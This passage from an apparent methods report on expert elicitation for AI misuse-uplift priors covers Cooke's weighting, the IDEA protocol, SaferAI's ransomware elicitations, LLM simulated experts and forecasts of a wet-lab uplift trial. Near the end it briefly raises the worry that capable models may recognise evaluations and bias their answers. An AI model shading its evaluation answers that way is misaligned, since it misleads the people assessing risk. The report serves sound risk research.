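Performance weights are worth using only if they beat a plain average, which needs no seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two in 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. They scored each pooled distribution as if it were another expert. When they used the same seeds to set the weights and to score the result, performance weighting did better in all but one study, and its product score was on average 3.4 times as high. This test is easy to pass because the analyst has already seen the answers.

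For a harder test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of a study's seeds, scored the result on the other 20%, and averaged over every such split. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about one in a thousand. But the average advantage shrank from 3.4 times to 1.4 times, which they call the out-of-sample penalty.

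The penalty is in calibration. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted distributions had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones and about twice the information. They scored higher overall because they were narrower, even though they were slightly less well calibrated. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small compared with the huge differences between individual experts, which is reasonable if the client wants a precise answer. It is less reassuring for a prior on AI uplift, because a prior that is too narrow can outweigh a trial with nine successes. An analyst who worries more about an overly narrow prior than a vague one has good reason to prefer equal weights.

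The success of performance weighting also varied between studies. When 80% of the seeds were used to set the weights, it scored twice as high as equal weighting in a study of biological agents but less than half as high in one labelled San Diego, although it had outscored equal weighting in both studies on the full set of seeds. The best expert's calibration predicted which studies would do well, while the number of experts or seeds did not, so the method seems to depend on having at least one well-calibrated expert.

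The decision analyst Robert Clemen started the argument about new questions in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of these results and confirmed the figures, but objected to the procedure. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it and lowers the weight of those who did well, so the recalculated weights are biased towards a bad prediction every time.

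Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights, because they predicted the tosses equally well, and the pooled probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the pooled probability of tails drops to 0.32. Removing a head instead lowers the pooled probability of heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, these drops make the method look about a hundred times worse than it is.

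Cooke's alternative was to divide the seeds in half, set the weights on one half and test them on the other, then swap. In 13 studies with at least 16 seeds, performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. His objection to Clemen's procedure is sound, though the bias should be small when one expert scores far above the others, because removing one question then hardly changes the weights. A weakness of his own count is that each study contributes two comparisons with the same experts. Other researchers applied Clemen's procedure to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke attribute part of the confusion to computer code that doesn't reproduce the standard software's results.

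In more recent work, Cooke tested whether differences between experts are just luck. He took 58 studies and randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members, 1,000 times per study, which removes any lasting difference in skill. Without such differences, the real panel's average calibration score would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of the shuffled scores. It ranked at about the 76th, which is almost impossible by chance over so many studies. Depending on the measure, though, between a fifth and a quarter of the individual panels may have had no real differences in skill, and weighting those experts by score would only have added noise.

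Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who mainly judge the method by its own score. A 2014 analysis of 62 studies gives the method some support on a different measure, finding that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of predictions on held-out seeds. An earlier Delft study found no significant difference in medians. Almost nobody has checked the answers to the target questions. Colson and Cooke report that the true values later became available in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed.

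### Three priors for the same trial

For their trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, Williams and colleagues combined the same three experts' views using equal weights, Cooke's method and SHELF. They then scored all three methods on the ten seed questions.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
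|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The logarithmic and quadratic scores depend mainly on how much probability density a distribution has at the true answer. SHELF scored best on both, but Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. Williams and colleagues conclude that there is "some evidence" for SHELF and recommend it when the experts have enough time.

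The priors for the trial itself also differed. Cooke's method dropped one expert and weighted the other two at 52% and 48%, so its priors were similar to the equally weighted ones. Equal weighting gave two-peaked priors for three of the five quantities. One of these was the chance that the new test would detect the disease in patients whom the standard test missed for another six months. The equally weighted prior made values near 80% and 100% likely but values near 90% unlikely, which no doctor is likely to believe. The SHELF priors were easier to interpret.

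This comparison doesn't establish which method is better. It used only three people and ten questions, and the gap between SHELF and Cooke's method on the logarithmic score is small. The comparison also favoured SHELF, because the SHELF group had a second attempt at each question. To score Cooke's method fairly on each question, Williams and colleagues set the weights from the other nine, the procedure Cooke considers biased against his method. All the scores come from the seed questions, not the trial, so the study doesn't show which prior came closest to the trial's results. The study is useful to an uplift team mainly because it shows that one panel can supply all three priors with little extra work, so the analyst can check whether the choice between them matters.

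### Where seeds for AI uplift could come from

The best seed questions are forecasts on the study's own subject that can be checked soon after the session. Hanea and Nane prefer forecasts to facts already on record, and the study's own subject to neighbouring ones. They treat recorded facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. The Great Lakes panel had nearly ideal seed questions because its members estimated figures that official reports had not yet published, such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, and then estimated the same quantities for 2025.

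General knowledge questions don't work as seed questions, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and their scores don't predict performance in their own field. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. For a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, they want at least 15 seed questions instead of the traditional eight to ten.

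For AI uplift, the obvious candidates are the results of earlier trials. Besides the Active Site trial and Gupta and colleagues' planning study, the published ones include:

- **RAND, 2024.** Teams planned a biological attack. Access to one chatbot slightly lowered their scores and access to another slightly raised them, and neither difference was significant.
- **OpenAI, 2024.** Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but the gains were not significant.
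- **Anthropic, early 2025.** Novices wrote somewhat better attack plans with AI, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.
- **Kevin Esvelt, 2025.** Biologists predicted the consequences of creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Those with AI did slightly worse, though not significantly so.
- **Romero-Severson and co-workers, 2025.** Ten novices tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Those with AI did a little better, but not significantly.
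- **Anthropic, late 2025.** In a desk-based virology task, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.
- **Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026.** In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the source of the 4.16-fold gain, 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems.
- **Anthropic, 2026.** Biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a catastrophic scenario and scored 0.64 with AI against 0.37 without it, a significant difference, though no protocol was fully workable.

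These eight headline results make poor seeds. They are only about half as many as Hanea and Nane recommend, and they mix ratios, marks out of ten and success rates. Only one comes from hands-on laboratory work, and it had ten participants. Anyone qualified for the panel has probably read several of them. An expert who remembers the figure of 4.16 can score well by putting a tight range around it, but the test is meant to measure how well she judges what she doesn't know. The results also come from old models. Knowing in 2026 how little GPT-4 helped in 2024 is weak evidence that someone can judge what next year's models will add.

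**Unpublished results** would solve the memory problem. AI developers run trials that they don't report in full. Meta, for example, has said it tested novice uplift for Llama 4 but gave no results. Hanea and Nane describe a precedent, in which seeds were taken from confidential reports of salmonella outbreaks. A developer would have to share its figures with the organisers, and its own staff couldn't take the test. Outsiders couldn't check the seeds until the developer published them. A third party could hold the answers until then.

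A trial in progress is a better source of seed questions. The Active Site sessions took eight weeks and the analysis took months more, so a panel questioned in that period would have been making real forecasts. Forecasters answered twelve scored questions about that trial, which shows that this is feasible. But an analyst should use those seeds to weight the experts for the next trial, not the same one. If she used a trial's results to choose the experts and again to update their prior, she would count the same evidence twice and end up too certain.

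**Intermediate outcomes** could supply as many seed questions as needed. Hong and colleagues set a milestone and a final pass mark for each task, and they followed participants through 22 steps, with the AI arm ahead at 21. They also recorded how long each task took, and the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. An expert who has read the paper is unlikely to remember what share of the control arm reached the third step of cloning, but she could look it up. A facilitator would therefore have to be present while she answered, as Hanea and Nane advise for any seed question whose answer is already on record.

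Forty questions about the same 153 people are not 40 independent tests, because an expert who overrates novices will be too high on nearly all of them. In the extreme case, the answers to ten questions would always move together and land in the same interval. A perfectly calibrated expert would then score 0.001 at best, because the formula gives low scores when the answers don't spread over all four intervals, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude her every time. Real answers are less correlated, but the stronger the correlation, the more the weights depend on who made the luckiest single guess about the recruits. Taking two or three questions from each of several trials would be safer than taking 15 from one.

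Small trials create another difficulty because their results depend partly on luck. A seed needs a known answer, so it must be about the trial's observed result ("What percentage of the 77 passed?"), while the target is the average over a very large group. An expert who treats the seed as a target will overlook the role of luck, give ranges that are too narrow and receive less weight for misreading the question. The organisers can explain the difference during training, or include a forecast of the next trial's observed result among the targets so that at least some targets match the seeds.

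Organisers who can't get enough trial results will have to draw seed questions from related subjects. University teaching laboratories may have records of how many students complete a cloning exercise at the first attempt. AI evaluators can ask what a newly released model will score on a biology benchmark and have the answer within days. But benchmark questions would favour AI evaluators, teaching records would favour instructors, and neither would test how well experts judge whether good advice leads to success at the bench. This is hard to predict. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seeds where a study spans several disciplines, or separate panels if resources allow.

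Even a balanced set of seeds would probably be too weak to justify giving one expert all the weight. An uplift team could still use it to find experts whose ranges are as badly wrong as B's, show them their results during training and ask them to reconsider before they answer the target questions. The team could then calculate the prior with both equal and performance weights. Colson and Cooke accept that equal weights may be better for a panel when performance weights do better on the full set of seeds but worse on held-out ones. Hanea and Nane prefer equal weights when every expert is poorly calibrated, because performance weighting could give all the weight to the least bad of them.

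## The IDEA protocol and its use with cybersecurity experts

The Sheffield method combines opinions through discussion, and Cooke's model combines them with a formula. The IDEA protocol uses both. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence alone and makes a private estimate.
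2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates and talk about why they differ.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by a plain average.

Participants discuss their estimates to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning, but they don't have to agree. A virologist who isn't persuaded can keep her number, and because the second estimate is private, she doesn't have to defy a senior colleague. Organisers can run the steps by email, in a meeting or both, which helps when the few qualified people live on different continents. According to Hemming and colleagues, most of the benefit comes from the first 5 to 12 participants. They also tried applying Cooke's weights to an IDEA panel that had made 13 forecasts about the Great Barrier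 Reef. The weights could improve the pooled judgements, but they stress that nobody can count on this in advance.

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never talk to one another. They repeatedly receive a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers converge. Researchers choose their own threshold for stopping, and *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports definitions of consensus ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version drops the search for consensus, fixes the number of rounds and averages the final distributions. It still differs from IDEA mainly in lacking open discussion.

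Anonymous written feedback protects a panel from a dominant member, but it is poor at revealing when two experts have read the question differently. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* warns that experts who answer remotely can misread the quantity, the evidence or the task, and so produce large disagreements. It recommends contact between experts even when a formula will combine their answers. However, experts who try to persuade one another no longer give independent judgements, and *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* points out that the usual formulas assume independence.

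### The four-step question

IDEA studies usually ask for each quantity in four steps. Here the virologist answers for the AI arm of a repeat of the Active Site trial:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible success rate? She says 5%.
2. What is the highest plausible rate? 30%.
3. What is your best estimate? 11%.
4. How confident are you that the true rate lies within your range?

The fourth answer has the largest effect on how much her opinion will count. The next table assumes that the analyst splits the remaining probability equally between the two tails and fits a Beta distribution to the range.

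| Her confidence in the range | Beta prior that fits | Prior weight | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Beta(3, 17) | 20 | 11% |
| 80% | Beta(2, 11) | 13 | 9% |
| 60% | Beta(1, 4.5) | 5.5 | 0% |

Depending on how confident an expert says she is in her range, the same range can carry as much information as data from 20 participants or from only five or six. At 60% confidence, the curve that fits her range also contradicts her best estimate, so the facilitator has to go back to her. The results of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues favour this format, but O'Hagan's airport exercise suggests that people use high percentages loosely. The facilitator should therefore show the expert the prior weight implied by her fourth answer, her stated confidence.

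### The first study: from hacking exercises to malware

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has run two IDEA studies with cybersecurity experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers the first, which looked at a single step of an attack: a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company with a targeted email and now needs working malware. The organisers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another project, and the experts estimated the success rate with AI.

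To specify how capable the AI was, the organisers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five exercises, with fastest times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve.

Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They met online for two hours, in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each exercise: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The organisers later removed two experts who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The averages below are calculated from the published individual estimates that the experts gave after discussion.

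| Fastest human time for the hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mainly because the groups disagreed. Group A argued that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B argued that the exercises are tidy and isolated, while real malware development involves messy, connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well.

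Both groups had the same information about the AI but disagreed about what can be inferred about real attacks from a benchmark score. More benchmark exercises would not settle that question, and the study recommends uplift trials instead. For someone planning a trial, the disagreement may be more useful than the percentages because it shows what the trial should measure.

On the four-hour exercise, discussion brought the answers within each group closer together, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The members of group A first said 40%, 55% and 60%, then revised to 55%, 60% and 60%. In group B, 32% and 35% both became 33%. By then group A had three members and group B had two, so group B's agreement was between two people who had been talking to each other. An analyst who treated the five answers as independent would get far too narrow a prior.

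It is unclear whether the conversations caused the split. The gap was already 16 points when the experts made their private estimates for the second exercise, after a single five-minute discussion, so the groups may have contained different kinds of people. Organisers could find out by assigning experts to two groups at random, which would be an easy way to check how much the result depends on which experts are in a group.

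The order of the exercises may also have affected the estimates. Because the exercises went from easy to hard, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. A random order would remove that pressure but make inconsistent answers more likely.

### The second study: fifty estimates each

The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered whole attacks. The team built nine scenarios but could question human experts about only one. In that scenario, a gang of about ten professionals with around $1 million attacks small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

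The scenario has ten quantities. Six are probabilities, such as the chance of getting into the network. The other four are the number of gangs, the number of attacks each gang attempts in a year, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI capability, again defined by the hardest benchmark task the model could solve. Each of these 50 estimates used the four-step question in two rounds, so one expert could give up to 400 numbers, plus written reasons. The experts worked alone before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters. To limit the burden, the team left out any stage that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, experts gave no written reason in 13% of cases, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which later repeated both studies with language models.

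The experts' estimates are meant to be reused. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that once experts have said what a given benchmark result implies, an analyst can use a new model's score to look up its estimate. This would suit uplift research, where models change faster than anyone can convene a panel. But every estimate obtained this way depends on the link between benchmarks and attacks, which the experts on the first panel disagreed about.

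The nine experts disagreed much more about counts and money than about probabilities. Disagreement about counts and money also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly level. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so experts who expect AI to make success almost certain give similar estimates, while the number of gangs has no upper limit.

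The subject matter probably contributed as well. Some experts thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to joining the ransomware business, since the established gang LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without an established gang. Knowing how to break into a network doesn't help much with that question. The chance of getting the victim to pay was one of the most disputed probabilities, because the experts couldn't tell whether a model that was good at code would also be good at negotiating. A panel for a laboratory trial should have an easier time, since it would mostly estimate success rates.

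Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, since disagreement from eight informed colleagues is a reason to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of her ranges and how far her best guesses were from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert at 0.08 is about as confident when she disagrees with the group as when she agrees with it.

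A facilitator could usefully raise this with such an expert, but weighting people by the measure would be a mistake because it does not indicate accuracy. The whole group may be wrong and the outlier right. Mixed units may also inflate the measure. If the calculation combines dollars with probabilities, ransom estimates will have both the widest ranges and the largest distances from the average, whatever the expert's attitude to disagreement.

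Two oddities suggest that 50 estimates may be too many. One expert gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability for one quantity. Another's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the stated figure for attackers without it.

### Turning the answers into distributions

The team fitted a curve to each set of answers, taking the expert's best guess as the most likely value. Probabilities got a Beta distribution. Counts and amounts of money got a PERT distribution, which is a Beta stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. If its most likely value is *m*, its mean is

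(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The computer adjusts *a* and *b* until the curve matches the expert's range and stated confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 15 attacks a year and the fitted curve runs from 5 to 60. The mean is then (5 + 4 × 15 + 60)/6, or 20.8. Averaging the experts' best guesses would miss this difference, which is one reason to fit whole curves first. A PERT distribution rules out anything above *b*, which is a drawback because rare disasters can account for much of the expected damage from cyberattacks. The team acknowledges that modelling such extremes separately would probably be more accurate.

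To combine the experts' estimates, the computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws all ten quantities from that person's curves. Each simulated result therefore reflects one person's view of the whole attack. Picking a new expert for every quantity would hide disagreement. Suppose an attack has three stages, and one expert gives each stage an 80% chance of success while another gives each 40%. Their overall figures are 51% and 6%, which average 29%. If the computer picked a new expert for each stage, the average would drop to 22%, and three quarters of the simulated attacks would mix the two views into one that neither expert holds.

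However, the computer still samples each stage separately from a single expert's curves, so the range for the whole attack will be too narrow if she has overrated attackers at every stage.

### Does a stated baseline inform or anchor?

In both studies the experts were told how well attackers do without AI, and that figure clearly influenced their answers. In the first study, the initial answers for the easiest exercise were 25%, 25.5%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 75%. One expert answered 25.1% for the second exercise, almost certainly by starting from 25% and adding a little.

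This question format is sound in itself because experts estimate a change from a known starting point, just as they estimate the AI arm in the Sheffield extension method after the control rate is fixed. Without a common baseline, one expert might picture amateurs and another a state intelligence service, and their answers would differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

The baseline does harm if it keeps people from adjusting their estimates as far as their reasons justify. Group A's 72% shows that a stated baseline of 25% doesn't always prevent large adjustments. Group B's 38% could reflect a belief that benchmarks are weak evidence, or a reluctance to move far from the baseline. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone received the same baseline.

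A mistake in the second study's briefing sheet shows how much can depend on the starting figure. The sheet gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. The question about ransoms could therefore refer to the average among victims who pay, $550,000, or the average over all successful attacks, $165,000. At the two lowest levels of AI capability, the human experts' median first answer was exactly $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same sheet to two panels of language models, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000. After they reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

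The two readings differ by a factor of 3.3. Going from the weakest AI to the strongest raised the human median by only 36%, to $750,000, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the AI whose effect the experts were asked to estimate. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert whose estimate was a third of its baseline overlooked information, but confusing the two readings could produce a gap of the same size.

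The team built the second study's baselines from incident reports and other public data, then had one expert review each scenario. The team concedes that reviewers who see a finished model may be biased towards its numbers. An uplift trial has a better source for its baseline, since it can use the Active Site control arm.

Organisers should state the baseline, its source and its uncertainty. They could also ask each expert for their own estimate first, to reveal disagreements that a common baseline would hide. In a pilot, they could tell half the participants that the baseline is 10% and the other half that it is 40%. If both halves add about the same number of percentage points, their answers may reflect habit more than reasoning about attackers.

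### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI had nine human experts for one scenario and none for the other eight, so it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional identities and asked each one for estimates. On the scenario the humans had also judged, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of counts and amounts of money were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI.

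The simulated experts' narrow ranges distorted some other results. In two scenarios, the answers implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but the team found a second cause. The baseline distributions had long upper tails, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical distributions. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't change, which accounts for part of the apparent reduction.

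Lorenz and Fritz repeated both studies with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the first, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 percentage points on average, while groups A and B differed by 16.6. In the second, both models were again close to the humans on probabilities. But for one of the counts, which had a stated baseline of 10, the final medians at the highest level of AI capability were 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. An analyst who has only one model's answer can't tell which way to adjust it, because one Claude model gave lower counts than the humans and another gave much higher ones.

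The written reasons do little to explain the estimates. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 named the same obstacles to growth in ransomware gangs, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but gave very different numbers.

When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to predict AI systems' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks from the scores of other systems, the average error was only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable, which matters because a prior needs a believable range at least as much as a good central estimate. The ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

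Five invented identities are also not equivalent to five experts. Answers from identities running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task before feedback and by 0.5 afterwards. Different models playing the same identity still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. An analyst who wants a range of views should therefore use several models and check how much their answers differed before they saw one another's.

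Feedback could also lead an expert to abandon a correct answer. In the ransom example, one simulated expert on the Opus 4.1 panel had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After a summary showed that the others' estimates were much lower, it cut its own to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its own estimate, noting that the others had probably read the question differently. Human panels face the same risk, so a facilitator should ask participants how they interpret the question before asking them to revise their estimates.

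Asking AI about the risk from AI is circular, and Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise when their answers bear on an evaluation and bias them accordingly. The errors described above went in both directions, so they don't look like a consistent attempt to play down the danger. But they came from 2025 models, and nobody could rule out such an attempt by a more capable one. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even where the models forecast just as well.

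A model released after an uplift trial is published may have seen the results in training, and having seen them would disqualify a human expert. Lorenz and Fritz ran a test that would partly address this problem. They asked their models to recall the Cybench scores without any supporting information, and the errors were about three to four times as large as in the main exercise. Poor recall suggests that a model is reasoning from the briefing, although it doesn't prove that the results had no influence.

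For now, simulated experts are most useful for preparing a human panel. Repeating the second study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. At that price, organisers can test every question for ambiguity before a virologist sees it. They can also remove items from the evidence dossier one at a time to see which removals change the answers.

### Choosing a protocol

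Soares and colleagues compare the main protocols and don't conclude that any one is best. The choice depends largely on whether the experts can meet and how many quantities the analyst needs. Cooke's model adds proportionally the most questions when the list of quantities is short. Williams and colleagues, for example, asked ten seed questions to weight estimates of only five quantities. Delphi needs neither a meeting nor seed questions, but it is slow. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate of three to four months for a three-round study.

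A laboratory trial with two arms and three or four steps requires experts to estimate fewer than ten quantities. The Sheffield method suits such a trial if the panel can spend a day or two together, because there is time to argue about each quantity. IDEA is the better choice if the panel can only meet for a video call. A model of a whole cyberattack has dozens of quantities, which is too many for a Sheffield workshop, and SaferAI's experience suggests that 50 estimates per person is close to the limit even for IDEA. Organisers who need more could divide the quantities among several panels by expertise. For example, people who study criminal markets could estimate the number of gangs.

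| Protocol | Panel | Time and money | Number of quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield method | Four to eight people who can meet and will listen to one another | A day or two together, with an experienced facilitator | Fewer than ten |
| Cooke's classical model | People who need not meet, in a field with good seed questions | An interview with each expert, plus the work of finding 10 to 15 seeds | Up to about 35, if the experts have a day or more |
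| IDEA | Five to 12 people in different places who can join a call | Two rounds of work alone and one discussion | Ten to 30; 50 is a heavy load |
| Delphi | People who cannot meet, or who would defer to a senior member | Little staff time per round, but often several months in total | Ten to 20, because experts revisit every one in each round |
| Language models | No panel, or a human panel still in preparation | Minutes, and usually under $100 | Hundreds, for testing questions and evidence but not as the only source of a prior |

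## How superforecasters and domain experts have done on AI uplift

The prior will depend on whom the organisers question, whichever protocol they choose. Studies of AI misuse often question domain experts, such as virologists, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The two groups can be compared on the Active Site trial because the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from both before the results were in.

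### Predicting the Active Site trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents predicted what percentage of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median predictions were between those of the other two groups.

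| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters' estimate was close for the control arm but three times too high for the AI arm. Chance probably doesn't explain the error. If the true rate with AI were 16%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in 280 trials. The virologists' 30% for the control arm is much harder to defend, since at that rate the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people is about one in two million.

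The group that did worst at predicting success rates may not have done worst at predicting uplift, since the groups rank differently in the last column of the table. The virologists' medians imply the smallest uplift, a ratio of 1.33, which almost matches the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues got by pooling all five tasks. The superforecasters' 2.0 is also inside the interval around that estimate, so the trial can't show which group was right about the ratio. A ratio of two group medians is also a rough measure, because it may not match any one person's forecast.

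The groups were small, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues checked this with t-tests, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ.

| Comparison | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else, with AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Virologists and everyone else, without AI | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
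| Superforecasters and all domain experts, with AI | 16% and 40% | 0.239 |
| Superforecasters and all domain experts, without AI | 8% and 20% | 0.727 |

None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The last one looks odd given medians of 8% and 20%. A t-test compares means, and a few very high forecasts may have brought the two means close together while the medians stayed far apart. A rank-based test would suit such skewed forecasts better.

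Parry and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new panel at random from the real respondents and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of these draws, superforecasters had the lowest median, biosecurity experts the next and virologists the highest. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which is somewhat too strong because up to a quarter of the draws may have given a different order. A bootstrap also accounts only for chance in who joined the panel, so it doesn't show whether the same order would hold for another trial.

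The best evidence of a real difference comes from a score covering 12 questions about the trial. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 respondents using a rule that rewards ranges for being both accurate and informative. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. A random draw of 15 respondents would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But the choice of the top fifth was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who overrated the novices on one question probably did so on most of the others. The rule also favours people who have practised giving ranges, as superforecasters have, but this suits an analyst building a prior, because she needs believable ranges.

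### Why the virologists were furthest off

The virologists overrated AI, but most of their error came from overrating novices. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 35 percentage points too high, and 23 of those points were already in their forecast for the control arm. The superforecasters mainly overrated AI. Their median for the AI arm was 11 points too high, and less than two of those points came from the control arm.

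The trial's own planners made a similar mistake. Hong and colleagues report that novices found the protocols considerably harder than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. Their planning figure for the AI arm was 40.4%, almost exactly the virologists' median, so the error does not seem to be limited to those 17 people.

Parry and colleagues offer no evidence on why the virologists went wrong, so the following explanations are conjecture. Virologists usually see beginners who have a supervisor and a protocol, but the trial's participants had neither. Someone who has cultured cells for 20 years may also have forgotten how many small things went wrong at the start.

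Alternatively, some virologists may have thought about a typical task when the question was about all three. The average success rate across the three core tasks was 28% in the control arm and 34% in the AI arm, close to the virologists' forecasts of 30% and 40%, though this could be coincidence. The institute could check by comparing the virologists' forecasts for single tasks, if it asked for them, with their forecasts for the whole sequence.

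The 17 virologists may also have believed, after careful thought, that laboratory work is easier than outsiders think. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make a similar argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their co-writers, scientists at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, think biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers. Their essay shows that some experienced scientists hold this view, but it appeared a year after the survey and isn't evidence of what the virologists thought.

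### The dates for AI matching virologists

Experts made the opposite error in an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how it would change under 13 AI capability scenarios.

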